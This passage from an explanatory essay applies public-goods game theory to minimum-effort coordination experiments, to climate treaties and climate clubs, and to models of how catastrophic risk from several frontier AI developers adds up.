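where V is the payoff a player expects from an option and λ measures how closely choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0, all seven numbers are equally likely. At λ = 0.1, people choose an option worth 10 points less than another about 37% as often. At λ = 0.9, they choose it only about once for every 8,000 times they choose the better one.

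The model predicts that more careful players will end up at an effort of 1 without an institution, because they take better account of the danger from others, and at 7 in a full institution. For intermediate values of λ, efforts rise when an institution is possible but stay below the best level, which matches the data. Small errors have large effects under the minimum rule here too. If each of eight members independently proposes 7 with a probability of 90%, all eight will do so only 43% of the time.

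The model has a free parameter, and a middle value will naturally produce middling results. It does better than the other methods the article considers, all of which predict perfect coordination. Still, some of the low proposals may have come from people who hadn't understood that a high one was safe, or who were annoyed with their group after ten bad rounds. Members saw only the lowest proposal, not who had made it, so they couldn't pressure that person.

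The remaining subjects played a harsher game, in which anyone who chose more than the group's lowest effort earned nothing that round. They were much stricter about membership. When some people stayed out, those who had joined went ahead with the institution in only 3 of 32 cases, compared with 39 of 46 in the ordinary game. Institutions that everyone joined became more common over time. The lowest effort averaged 3.54 with the option of an institution and 1.67 without it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, partly because one group of eight without the option chose 7 in all 20 rounds.

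Other remedies have worked in the laboratory but are harder to apply outside it. Caparrós and colleagues cite experiments in which efforts rose substantially once groups could exclude members, so that a low contributor no longer determined everyone's result. But excluding a low contributor doesn't protect the group from a disaster that reaches insiders and outsiders alike. *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025) found that coordination improved when players bargained over how to share what they had produced, which lets them give a low contributor a smaller share. People can't divide safety from a common disaster in this way.

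### From students to governments and companies

In *The Corona-Pandemic*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) apply these results to governments. They argue that measures against the coronavirus have the incentives of a weakest-link good, and that the experiments don't support the idea that coordination will happen on its own. This seems a fair use of the evidence. The students in the minimum-effort games knew the payoffs, had the same interests and gained nothing by doing less than the rest, yet large groups still failed to reach the best equilibrium. Governments and companies usually face the same problem along with other difficulties, so they can't count on reaching the best equilibrium just because they would all prefer it.

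Governments and companies may fail more or less often than the students did. A student picks a number within minutes, while a government can take years over a treaty, consult its experts and inspect what others do. The effect of a simple pledge in Vienna suggests that contact between governments could help a great deal. Some of the students who gave nothing may have been confused or careless, and a ministry or company board has more chances to catch such mistakes. But it may also refuse to contribute on purpose, because its costs are higher or it doubts the danger. The games of van Huyck, Carlsson, Caparrós and their colleagues didn't test this case, since every player in a group had the same payoffs.

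The stakes were small. Subjects in Innsbruck earned about €13 for an hour, and those in Texas could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 for two hours. Larger stakes wouldn't necessarily bring more cooperation. Multiplying every payoff by a million doesn't change the equilibria, and for a player who cares only about the average payoff, it doesn't change how confident that player must be in the others. In the model that Caparrós and colleagues use, larger payoffs have the same effect as a higher λ. Players become more careful, which lowers effort if they act separately and raises it if they have all joined an institution. Nobody has tested this with amounts that would matter to a government.

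Group size is easier to compare. A treaty among nearly 200 states has far more participants than any of these experiments, while the number of frontier AI developers is closer to the size of the laboratory groups. But with the Texas payoffs and no institution, the lowest effort even in groups of eight averaged 1.48 over their last ten rounds, so a small number of participants may not be enough by itself to produce high effort.

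## Climate mitigation and its treaties

The laboratory results suggest that a treaty that depends on equal effort from nearly 200 states is unlikely to succeed. Climate mitigation doesn't depend on equal effort, because the climate responds to total emissions and one country's cuts can replace another's. But this also lets each country leave the cuts to others.

### A tonne counts the same everywhere

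Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere long enough for winds to mix it around the world, so the warming from a tonne doesn't depend on which country emitted it. Warming also rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes:

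warming from CO₂ ≈ 0.45°C × (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

Here Eᵢ is everything country i has emitted so far, in trillions of tonnes. The 0.45 is uncertain, and an older IPCC range quoted in *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* works out at 0.2 to 0.7°C. But the uncertainty applies equally to every country's tonnes, so it doesn't affect the reason for adding them up.

Fossil fuels and cement release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, enough to warm the world by 0.017°C. In 2024, China accounted for nearly a third of this, the United States about 13%, India about 8% and the European Union between 6% and 7%. The 100 lowest-emitting countries together produce at most about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

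Suppose a treaty halves the emissions of all its members. If every country joins, world emissions fall by 50%. If the hundred smallest emitters stay out, emissions still fall by about 48.5%, and if only the United States stays out, they fall by about 43.5%. A country's absence reduces the total cut in proportion to its emissions, but it doesn't make the other members' cuts worthless.

Warming from carbon dioxide depends on total emissions, but some related problems work differently. Methane breaks down within a decade or so, so the timing of emissions matters more. Damage may rise faster than temperature. One successful inventor of a clean technology, or one country that tries geoengineering, could affect everyone without matching effort elsewhere.

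### What countries would do alone

A government that cares only about its own country still has some reason to cut emissions, because part of the damage falls at home. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimates how strong that reason is. He starts from the social cost of carbon, the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and assumes that each country suffers a share of the damage equal to its share of the world economy. The most a country would pay to avoid a tonne is then

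its share of world output × the global social cost of carbon

If avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth $25 to the world, a country with a tenth of the world economy would pay only up to $2.50 to avoid it.

Larger countries do more because they bear more of the damage themselves. To find the world average, Nordhaus weights each country's carbon price by the country's size. As a fraction of the efficient price, this average equals the sum of the squared shares of world output. That is 10% for ten equal countries (10 × 0.1²) and 1% for a hundred. With the actual sizes of national economies it is about 12%, and a more detailed model with twelve regions gives 11%.

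This calculation implies that countries following their own interests would stop at roughly an eighth of the efficient carbon price, and a treaty would have to make up the difference. It leaves out ideology and domestic politics, so some governments will do more than it suggests and some less.

### Why self-enforcing climate treaties are small

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled which countries would join a treaty and stay in it. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published a worked example from an earlier version of the model. Each country's payoff is

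w × Q − c × qᵢ²/2

where qᵢ is the country's own cut in emissions, Q is the total cut by all countries, w is what each unit of the total is worth to each country, and c determines how quickly the cost of cutting rises.

Countries first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose the emissions cuts that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. An outsider cuts until the next unit would cost it more than it gains, which happens at w/c. Each of the k signatories counts the benefit to all k, so it cuts k times as much as an outsider.

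The treaty is stable, or self-enforcing, if none of its k members would do better as an outsider to a treaty of k − 1, and no outsider would do better as a member of a treaty of k + 1.

FAO's example has ten identical countries. With its numbers rescaled so that w and c are both 1, the results are:

| Signatories | Cut by each signatory | Total cut | Payoff to a signatory | Payoff to an outsider | Combined payoff |
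|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 500 |

A member of a four-country treaty gets a payoff of 14. If it leaves, the other three keep cooperating and it gets 15.5 as an outsider, so the four-country treaty is unstable. A member of a three-country treaty gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. The largest stable treaty has three members and achieves only about 12% of the gain from full cooperation among all ten countries.

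A country that leaves a treaty of k members reduces its own cut from k units to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2 in costs. The remaining members respond by each cutting one unit less, so the total cut falls by 2(k − 1), and the leaver loses that amount in benefits. In a treaty of ten, a country that leaves saves 49.5 and loses 18. The saving grows roughly with the square of the membership, while the loss grows only linearly. The two are equal at three members, however many countries there are. With a hundred countries, a treaty of three would achieve about 0.1% of the possible gain.

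The other nine countries could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if one left. The leaver would then get 9.5 instead of 50, which would be more than enough to deter it. But once it had left, the nine would each get 41.5 by continuing to cooperate and only 9.5 by carrying out the threat, so a potential leaver has no reason to believe them.

Interacting repeatedly doesn't remove this difficulty. In theory, patient players can sustain full cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by punishing anyone who defects. But Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that this assumes countries can't renegotiate, and in practice they do. Once the punishment begins to hurt everyone, they have a reason to call it off. Barrett's 1994 article also modelled a repeated game with renegotiation, and again found that treaties could do little.

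FAO notes that other assumptions about costs and benefits can produce a treaty with any number of members, from none to all. But with many countries, large treaties appear only if full cooperation would be little better than no cooperation. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a later article by Barrett, includes a simpler model that shows why. Each country either cuts emissions by one unit at a cost of 1 or does nothing, and each unit cut is worth b to every country. If k members all cut, each gains k × b, so they cut only if k × b is more than 1. The stable treaty has the smallest membership that meets this condition, because if any member left, the rest would stop cutting.

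For ten countries:

| Value of a unit to each country (b) | Members of the stable treaty | Gain from the treaty | Gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

The treaty shrinks as the gain from full cooperation grows. When cuts are worth little, they are worthwhile only if seven of the ten countries make them, so each of the seven knows that the treaty would end if it left. When cuts are very valuable, two countries will make them on their own, and the other eight can rely on them.

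These models don't explain which countries join, since in each of them an outsider does better than a member. FAO suggests that differences between countries would help explain this, because those with the most to gain would be the most likely to join. Nordhaus gives the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States as a possible example of a small coalition of this kind.

Governments do sign large environmental treaties, which also seems to conflict with the models. About 150 countries signed the climate convention at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Barrett answers that countries can free ride inside a treaty if they all join but promise little more than they would have done anyway. In that case, the number of signatures is a poor measure of the treaty's effect on emissions.

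### Leakage

In the ten-country example, an outsider cuts the same amount whatever the members do. In practice, it may emit more because the members emit less, which economists call leakage. If a carbon tax makes steel more expensive inside the treaty area, some production moves to countries without a tax. If members burn less oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. A third kind of leakage can occur without trade. If each additional tonne does more damage than the one before, the members' cuts reduce the benefit an outsider gets from its own cuts, so it cuts less.

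If a treaty's members cut emissions by 100 million tonnes and countries outside it emit 20 million more as a result, the net cut is 80 million tonnes and the leakage rate is 20%. The effect on the climate still depends on total emissions, but one country's cuts now lead another to contribute less.

Leakage can also make an otherwise workable treaty fail. When b is 0.3 in the all-or-nothing model, four members each gain 1.2 from their joint cuts, at a cost of 1 each. If 20% of the effect leaks, each gains only 0.96, which is less than the cost, and the treaty needs five members. The leakage rate should fall as more countries join, because production has fewer places to move to. This is a reason for a climate agreement to include any country that could take over a large share of heavy industry, even one that emits little now.

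### Participation and depth in three treaties

Treaty designers often have to choose between a broad agreement that asks little and a narrow one that asks a lot. Barrett argues that breadth is especially attractive for climate mitigation because it lowers the total cost. In his 1994 model, with c equal to 1, ten countries that cut 10 units each reduce emissions by 100 units at a total cost of 500. Five countries would have to cut 20 units each to match that, at a total cost of 1,000. So although no single small country is needed, leaving out a large part of the world makes the same target much more expensive.

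The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for high-income countries, which agreed to reduce their emissions to 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. Developing countries had no such limits. The United States helped design the treaty but never ratified it. Before it came into force, Barrett objected that the negotiators had concentrated on targets and timetables and given little thought to how to keep countries in the treaty.

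Nordhaus later tested this criticism in a simulation. He began with a coalition of the countries that had Kyoto targets, set no penalty for leaving, and let any country or group of countries change its decision if it could do better. In every run the coalition collapsed until no country cut emissions by more than it would have alone. The result depends on his assumption that governments pursue only national economic gain, but it suggests that poor diplomacy and an uncooperative US Senate weren't the only causes of Kyoto's troubles.

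Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that tightening Kyoto's limits would not have helped unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. Barrett links the two because a country that can leave without penalty can also escape any penalty for breaking the rules, and a punishment strong enough to keep it from leaving will also deter it from cheating.

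The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country write its own pledge, and a country faces no penalty if it pledges little or misses its target. Nearly every state joined. The pledged emissions cuts add up to less than the agreement's temperature goal requires (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*).

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It gave notice in November 2019, left a year later, rejoined in 2021, gave notice again in January 2025 and has been outside since 27 January 2026. After the first notice, Pomerleau (2020), in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club*, observed that the country could abandon this voluntary pact without penalty. Iran, Libya and Yemen never ratified the agreement. Under the sum rule, the loss of a country with 13% of fossil emissions is serious but limited,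 because each tonne that other countries cut still reduces warming as much as before.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, combined wide participation with deep cuts. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that 24 countries negotiated the treaty and all United Nations members later ratified it. It also reports that developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world did so by 2010.

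One reason for this success was a ban on trade in the controlled substances between parties and non-parties. Ruhr University Bochum's slides add such a ban to the all-or-nothing model, which turns it from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose there are ten countries, b is 0.3, and each country loses 0.2 for every other country it can no longer trade with. If only a few have joined, a new member loses most of its trade and is better off outside. The tipping point is seven members, after which a country loses more by staying out than by cutting emissions, so it joins too. When all ten are members, each gets 3, and a country that left would get 1.9.

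A ban of this kind works only if countries believe that the members will enforce it, since members also lose trade by doing so. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was credible mainly because of leakage. If members had kept buying from outsiders, CFC production would have moved abroad and undone the members' own cuts, so they had a reason to enforce the ban. When Russia threatened not to comply, the parties hinted that they might restrict its trade, and this was enough. The treaty also paid developing countries' costs of compliance, which made the threat of sanctions against them fairer.

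It is hard to say how much the trade ban contributed to the Montreal Protocol's success. Manufacturers could replace CFCs at a modest cost, so the treaty required much less than an end to fossil fuels would. CFCs were also used in a limited range of products, whereas producing almost anything emits some carbon dioxide. Barrett concluded in 1999 that a similar ban for climate would have to cover so much trade that it could threaten the trading system.

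| Treaty | Main obligation | Participation | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | Binding limits for high-income countries | Partial; the United States never ratified | None |
| Paris | A pledge that each country sets itself | Nearly universal; the United States left in January 2026 | None |
| Montreal | Phase-out of listed chemicals | Universal | Loss of trade in those chemicals with members |

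### A climate club

Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty for countries that stay out of a climate agreement. Members of a "climate club" would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum. To give other countries a reason to join, members would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon a product contains.

His model divides the world into 15 regions and sets the agreed carbon price equal to the social cost of carbon. In one example, the price is $25 a tonne and every high-income country except the United States has joined. Without a tariff, the United States would gain $7 billion a year from climate policy by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining.

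Most of the gain from joining comes from charging tariffs on countries that remain outside. An importer as large as the United States can make foreign sellers bear part of a small tariff, and in the example its trade gains come to $36.7 billion. This gain disappears once everyone has joined. Members then stay to avoid the cost of being the only country outside, which for the United States would be about $10 billion a year with a 2% tariff.

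Nordhaus simulated 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Some of the results were:

| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four tested | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |

Without a tariff, no region joined the club. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a small tariff brought in every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff didn't achieve full participation. A country with a tenth of the world economy already has reason to charge itself $2.50 when the global social cost is $25, and $10 when it is $100. Joining therefore raises its price from $2.50 to $25, or from $10 to $100. The second increase costs about 16 times as much as the first if costs rise with the square of the price, while the penalty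 for staying out doesn't grow.

The club is most stable at carbon prices that would leave most emissions in place, which is a serious limitation. In the model, a price of $25 would reduce emissions by only about 18%, and $50 by 36%. A price of $100 would reduce them by 72% if everyone joined. Nordhaus expects deeper cuts to require cheaper clean technology.

The simulations also assume that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs. Nordhaus proposes changing international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but countries that expect to be targets would have to accept the change. If they retaliated anyway, members would lose some of the trade gains that attracted them. He warns that because a club could endanger the trading system, countries should adopt one only if the climate benefits are clearly worth the risk.

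Fairness is another difficulty. A uniform price falls hardest on economies that depend on coal and other carbon-intensive production. South Africa joined in 45% of the simulations with a tariff, the lowest rate of any region, while Canada joined in 88%. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries until their incomes rise. Countries would also disagree about the price. With a global social cost of $25 and a 5% tariff, his model gives a preferred price of $14 for China, $28 for the United States and $38 for the European Union.

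Iverson (2024) relaxes the requirement for a single carbon price. In his two-tier club, countries in the second tier must charge a fixed fraction of the average price in the first tier or face tariffs. The stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union, and the arrangement achieves about a third of the efficient cut in emissions, four and a half times what countries would do alone. Reluctant countries have to do less under this design, but it needs the United States to help found the club, which looks unlikely while it is outside even the voluntary Paris Agreement.

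### Carbon border charges in 2026

No club of this kind exists, but the European Union now charges for the carbon emitted in making some imports. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilizers, electricity and hydrogen. After a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions, the charge began to apply to goods imported from 1 January 2026. Importers are due to start paying it in February 2027, by buying certificates. The United Kingdom plans to introduce a similar charge in 2027.

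The European charge is based on the carbon content of each product, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the producer's country. This gives other governments a modest reason to tax carbon themselves, since they would collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. In 1999, Barrett thought it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions behind every traded good. The European Union has avoided part of this problem by limiting the charge to a few basic materials.

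A border charge on carbon content is better suited to reducing leakage than to bringing countries into a treaty. Most of a country's emissions come from things it doesn't export, so a government could pay the charge on its steel exports and leave the rest of its economy unchanged. Nordhaus gives the example of coal-fired power stations in the United States, which exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a charge on those exports would have hardly any effect. In his simulations, such charges did little to promote deep cuts.

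### If there is a catastrophic threshold

Barrett's 1994 model assumes that each extra tonne of emissions does about as much harm as the one before. But the climate may have thresholds beyond which a large ice sheet collapses or some other abrupt change begins. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) adds a catastrophe to the earlier model, so that every country suffers a further loss of X if the total cut in emissions falls short of a critical amount.

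Suppose the same ten countries, again with w and c equal to 1, can avoid catastrophe only if their cuts total 150 units. Each could cut 15. If one country went back to cutting 1 unit, it would save 112 in costs and lose 14 in ordinary climate benefits, a net gain of 98 before counting the catastrophe. It therefore prefers to cut 15 if the catastrophe would cost it more than 98.

There is still a bad equilibrium in which every country cuts only 1 unit, because no country would find it worthwhile to bring the total to 150 alone. The aggregate-effort problem has therefore become an assurance game, and a treaty can help by letting countries agree on the good equilibrium. A self-enforcing treaty can include every country, because leaving would either bring on the disaster or force the leaver to do more by itself, which Barrett describes as nature enforcing the agreement.

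This works only if the catastrophe is bad enough. In the example, avoiding the catastrophe is best for the group if each country would lose more than 12.5 from it. If the loss is between 12.5 and 98, each country would still rather leave the cuts to the others, so the problem remains a prisoner's dilemma.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss makes little difference, because countries that care about average outcomes can use the expected loss. Uncertainty about the threshold is much more damaging. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the catastrophe would cost each country 200. Near a total of 150, one more unit lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, which is worth 2 to the country that provides it. Including the ordinary benefit of 1, the country gains 3 from a unit that costs it about 15. If the threshold were known, the same unit could decide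 whether the catastrophe happened, but when it is uncertain, each country has a reason to cut back, and free riding returns.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this theory with 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost money. The students first proposed a group total and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

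The known threshold was 150 chips and the known loss was €15. In the uncertain versions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the loss anywhere from €10 to €20.

| Threshold | Loss | Groups that avoided the loss | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Known | Uncertain | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Uncertain | Known | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

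Both failures with a known threshold happened because one student gave much less than promised. Only the total counted, so the others could have made up the difference, but they had aimed almost exactly at 150 and had no warning. An aggregate-effort good with a sharp threshold can therefore be almost as vulnerable to one defector as a weakest-link good, unless the group aims above the threshold.

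When the threshold was uncertain, students made more ambitious proposals but gave less. Their proposals for the group averaged 166 chips and their pledges totaled 158, but they gave only 77. Most gave less than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg see a resemblance to climate negotiations, in which governments agree on a goal, pledge too little to reach it and may then fall short of the pledges.

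These groups did much worse than the Vienna sum groups did with the same wide range. One difference is that the expensive chips cost €1 in Magdeburg, twice as much as in Vienna, so the collapse may be less complete when the last part of the effort is cheap. Even in Magdeburg, students gave about half the amount needed to meet the middle of the range, although the theory predicted they would give nothing. In the climate case, half the effort would still reduce gradual warming.

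Better science might restore cooperation if it located the threshold closely enough. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that groups could handle a small uncertainty about the threshold, but that cooperation would fail once the uncertainty passed a certain level. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in Barrett and Dannenberg's tests, 80% of groups avoided catastrophe when the threshold was known to be 150. When the range was 145 to 155, 40% did. When it was 140 to 160 or wider, none did.

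Real governments would receive better information only after years of uncertainty, and Hurlstone and colleagues tried to reproduce this. Groups of six played ten rounds with a threshold between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The wider range didn't help, but the narrower one increased contributions and seemed to make catastrophe less likely, though the reduction in catastrophe wasn't statistically reliable.

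Climate science is far from that precision. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the threshold for the large polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Governments would also need to know how their emissions affect concentrations and temperatures, and there may be several thresholds at different levels. Unless researchers narrow these ranges a great deal, the risk of catastrophe makes deeper cuts more valuable without giving any one country much more reason to make them.

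## How the risks from several AI developers combine

Careful AI developers may be unable to offset the risk from a reckless one, whereas countries can offset another country's emissions. The usual argument for calling AI safety a weakest-link good therefore depends on the claim that a single failure could harm everyone.

### One failure may be enough

AI Safety Fundamentals' *global vulnerability*, an introduction to the problem of governing AI, argues that harmful decisions by a minority of the companies and governments involved may be enough to cause a catastrophe. That minority could perhaps even be a single actor with good intentions who wrongly believes that a system is safe. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other developers might still deploy dangerous ones.

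The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) developed soon "by any nation or group". *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, supports this broad warning by arguing that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If that is right, extra care at one company achieves very little. The contribution that matters is refraining from building such a system, and a single builder would undo everyone else's restraint.

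But the weakest-link formula assumes that only the least careful developer matters, which is a different claim from "one failure is enough". A chain that has to hold a weight of unknown size shows the difference. If its links have no hidden flaws, it breaks only when the weight is too much for the weakest link, so strengthening any other link is useless. If each link may have a hidden crack, any of them could break first. A longer chain is then more likely to fail, and even the links that look sound are worth checking.

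### A classification that uses all three rules

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, avoid putting AI safety into a single class. Their paper, a joint work by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, divides it up as follows:

- **Aggregate effort:** Developing shared standards for assessing safety needs broad participation, as the restrictions on CFCs did.
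- **Weakest link:** Every place that develops or deploys AI needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. The comparison is with disease surveillance.
- **Best shot:** One team's breakthrough could help all developers. Examples are formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and techniques that make AI more robust.

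This classification is a useful guide to who should pay for what. It makes sense to concentrate money for a breakthrough on the most promising teams, and to send money for monitoring to the places with the least monitoring. But the classification covers individual safety measures, and the chance of a catastrophe depends on how they work together. For example, a breakthrough protects people only if developers adopt it.

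The aggregate-effort example is also not clear-cut. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with less burdensome rules. If one dangerous developer could escape a standard by moving, protection would depend more on the laxest country than on how many countries had adopted the standard. So to classify AI safety as a whole, we need to know what happens when one developer fails and the others don't.

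### Independent risks

In a hypothetical group of five developers, four are careful, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some fixed period. The fifth is reckless and has a 10% chance. Nobody knows the real probabilities.

One way to combine them is to assume independent risks, meaning that each developer has a separate chance of causing a catastrophe, unrelated to the others' chances. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses this assumption as its base case. The world survives only if every developer avoids disaster, so the chances of avoiding it multiply:

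chance of survival = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that developer i causes a catastrophe. With the five developers, the probability of survival is 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or 86.5%, so the total risk is 13.5%.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln(chance of survival) = −ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − … − ln(1 − pₙ)

Each term on the right is one developer's hazard. Each careful developer adds 0.010 and the reckless one adds 0.105, about ten times as much, for a total of 0.146. Measured this way, safety is an aggregate-effort good, because every developer's hazard adds to the total.

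Hazard also makes policies easier to compare. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which three companies develop AI at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to 40%. Hazard would fall by 63%, from 1.39 to 0.51. The same proportional cut in hazard would lower a 25% risk to 10%. The 75% and 40% figures come from a hypothetical scenario, so they don't show how well such a policy would work.

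When each developer's risk is small, cutting any one developer's risk by a percentage point lowers the total risk by nearly the same amount. In the example, reducing the reckless developer's risk from 10% to 9% lowers the total by 0.96 points, and reducing a careful developer's from 1% to zero lowers it by 0.87 points. If the reckless developer's risk were 90%, reducing it by one point would still lower the total by 0.96 points, but eliminating a careful developer's 1% risk would lower it by only 0.10 points. Independent risks therefore add up almost like tonnes of carbon dioxide when they are all low, and behave more like a weakest link as one of them approaches certainty. This is why someone who expects any superintelligence to be fatal can reasonably describe AI safety as a weakest-link problem without assuming anything about how the risks are related.

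When each developer's risk is high, the risks also overlap, so an extra developer adds little to the total. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the total risk should be roughly a third to a tenth. A commenter replies with a case in which three developers each have an 80% chance of reaching a deadly level of capability, and the first to get there has a 10% chance of having made its system safe. The chance that at least one gets there is 99.2%, so the chance of disaster is 89.3%. With only two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%. The third adds just 2.9 percentage points because the other two would probably have caused the disaster anyway. The post's author accepts the point and adds that the simple estimate works better when the risks are smaller.

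### A common threshold

In 1942, physicists feared that an atomic explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, uses this episode to introduce a different model. The American and German bomb projects faced the same unknown, which was whether a bomb of a certain size could ignite the air. The answer didn't depend on which country exploded it, so if one bomb of that size couldn't ignite the air, a second couldn't either.

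In Polborn's model, each developer chooses how far to go, x, where a higher number means fewer restrictions on the AI. There is a single danger level that nobody knows, and a catastrophe follows if any developer reaches it. If F(x) is the probability that the danger level is no higher than x, then

risk of catastrophe = F(the highest x that any developer chooses)

The common threshold assumption is that the same unknown danger level applies to every developer. In the five-developer example, there is a 1% chance that this level is low enough for the careful developers to reach, and a 10% chance that it is low enough for the reckless one to reach. Whenever a careful developer would cause a catastrophe, the reckless one would too, so the careful developers add nothing to the total risk, which is 10%.

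Polborn describes this as a weakest-link technology, and it matches the formula exactly. The developer who goes furthest shows the least restraint, as the loudest sleeper did in the dormitory. But the label applies only if the developers' risks come from the same unknown fact and the developers can be ranked on one scale, so that none is safer in one respect and more dangerous in another.

### Only the first system matters

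*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the winner's precautions count. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team that builds the first true AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Before anyone knows who will win, the total risk is an average of the developers' risks, weighted by each one's chance of winning, q:

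risk of catastrophe = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

If the five developers are equally likely to win, this comes to 2.8%. If the reckless developer has a 60% chance of winning because it spends less time on safety, the risk is 6.4%. The risk is 10% if the reckless developer is certain to win, the same as with a common threshold, and 1% if it is certain to lose.

The low figures are correct only if a safe first system would prevent every later developer from causing a catastrophe. No AI system provides that degree of protection today. Without it, the world would also face the losers' risks, and one of the other two models would apply.

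### What changes when a developer leaves

The three models give these results for the same five developers:

| Developers | Independent risks | Common threshold | First system, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 13.5% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Without the reckless one | 3.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Without one careful one | 12.7% | 10% | 3.3% |

Stopping the reckless developer does the most good in every column, so it is the priority whichever model is used. The effect of stopping one careful developer varies by model. With independent risks, the world becomes slightly safer. With a common threshold, it makes no difference. If only the first system matters, the world becomes more dangerous, because the reckless developer's chance of winning rises from 20% to 25%.

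This disagreement affects how companies should judge their own models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, report that some frontier companies have begun to assess marginal risk, meaning how much danger a new model adds to what competitors' models already pose. A careful company could correctly answer that it adds nothing if there is a common threshold, but the same company adds 0.9 percentage points if the risks are independent.

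Even with a common threshold, the test can give the wrong answer. Suppose there is a second reckless developer, also with a 10% risk. If only one of the two stops, the risk remains 10%, so each can truthfully claim to make no difference. But if both stopped, it would fall to 1%. The LessWrong post objects to marginal risk partly for this kind of reason, and also because small steps can add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by an amount that seems acceptable, the total rises ten times as fast as it would with one.

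### A thousand small actors

There could also be 1,000 small actors, such as minor companies or people using a downloaded model, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the small actors have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and the total risk including the five developers is 68%. With a common threshold, the risk stays at 10%, because none of the small actors goes as far as the reckless developer. If only the first system matters and no small actor can build it first, the risk stays at 2.8%.

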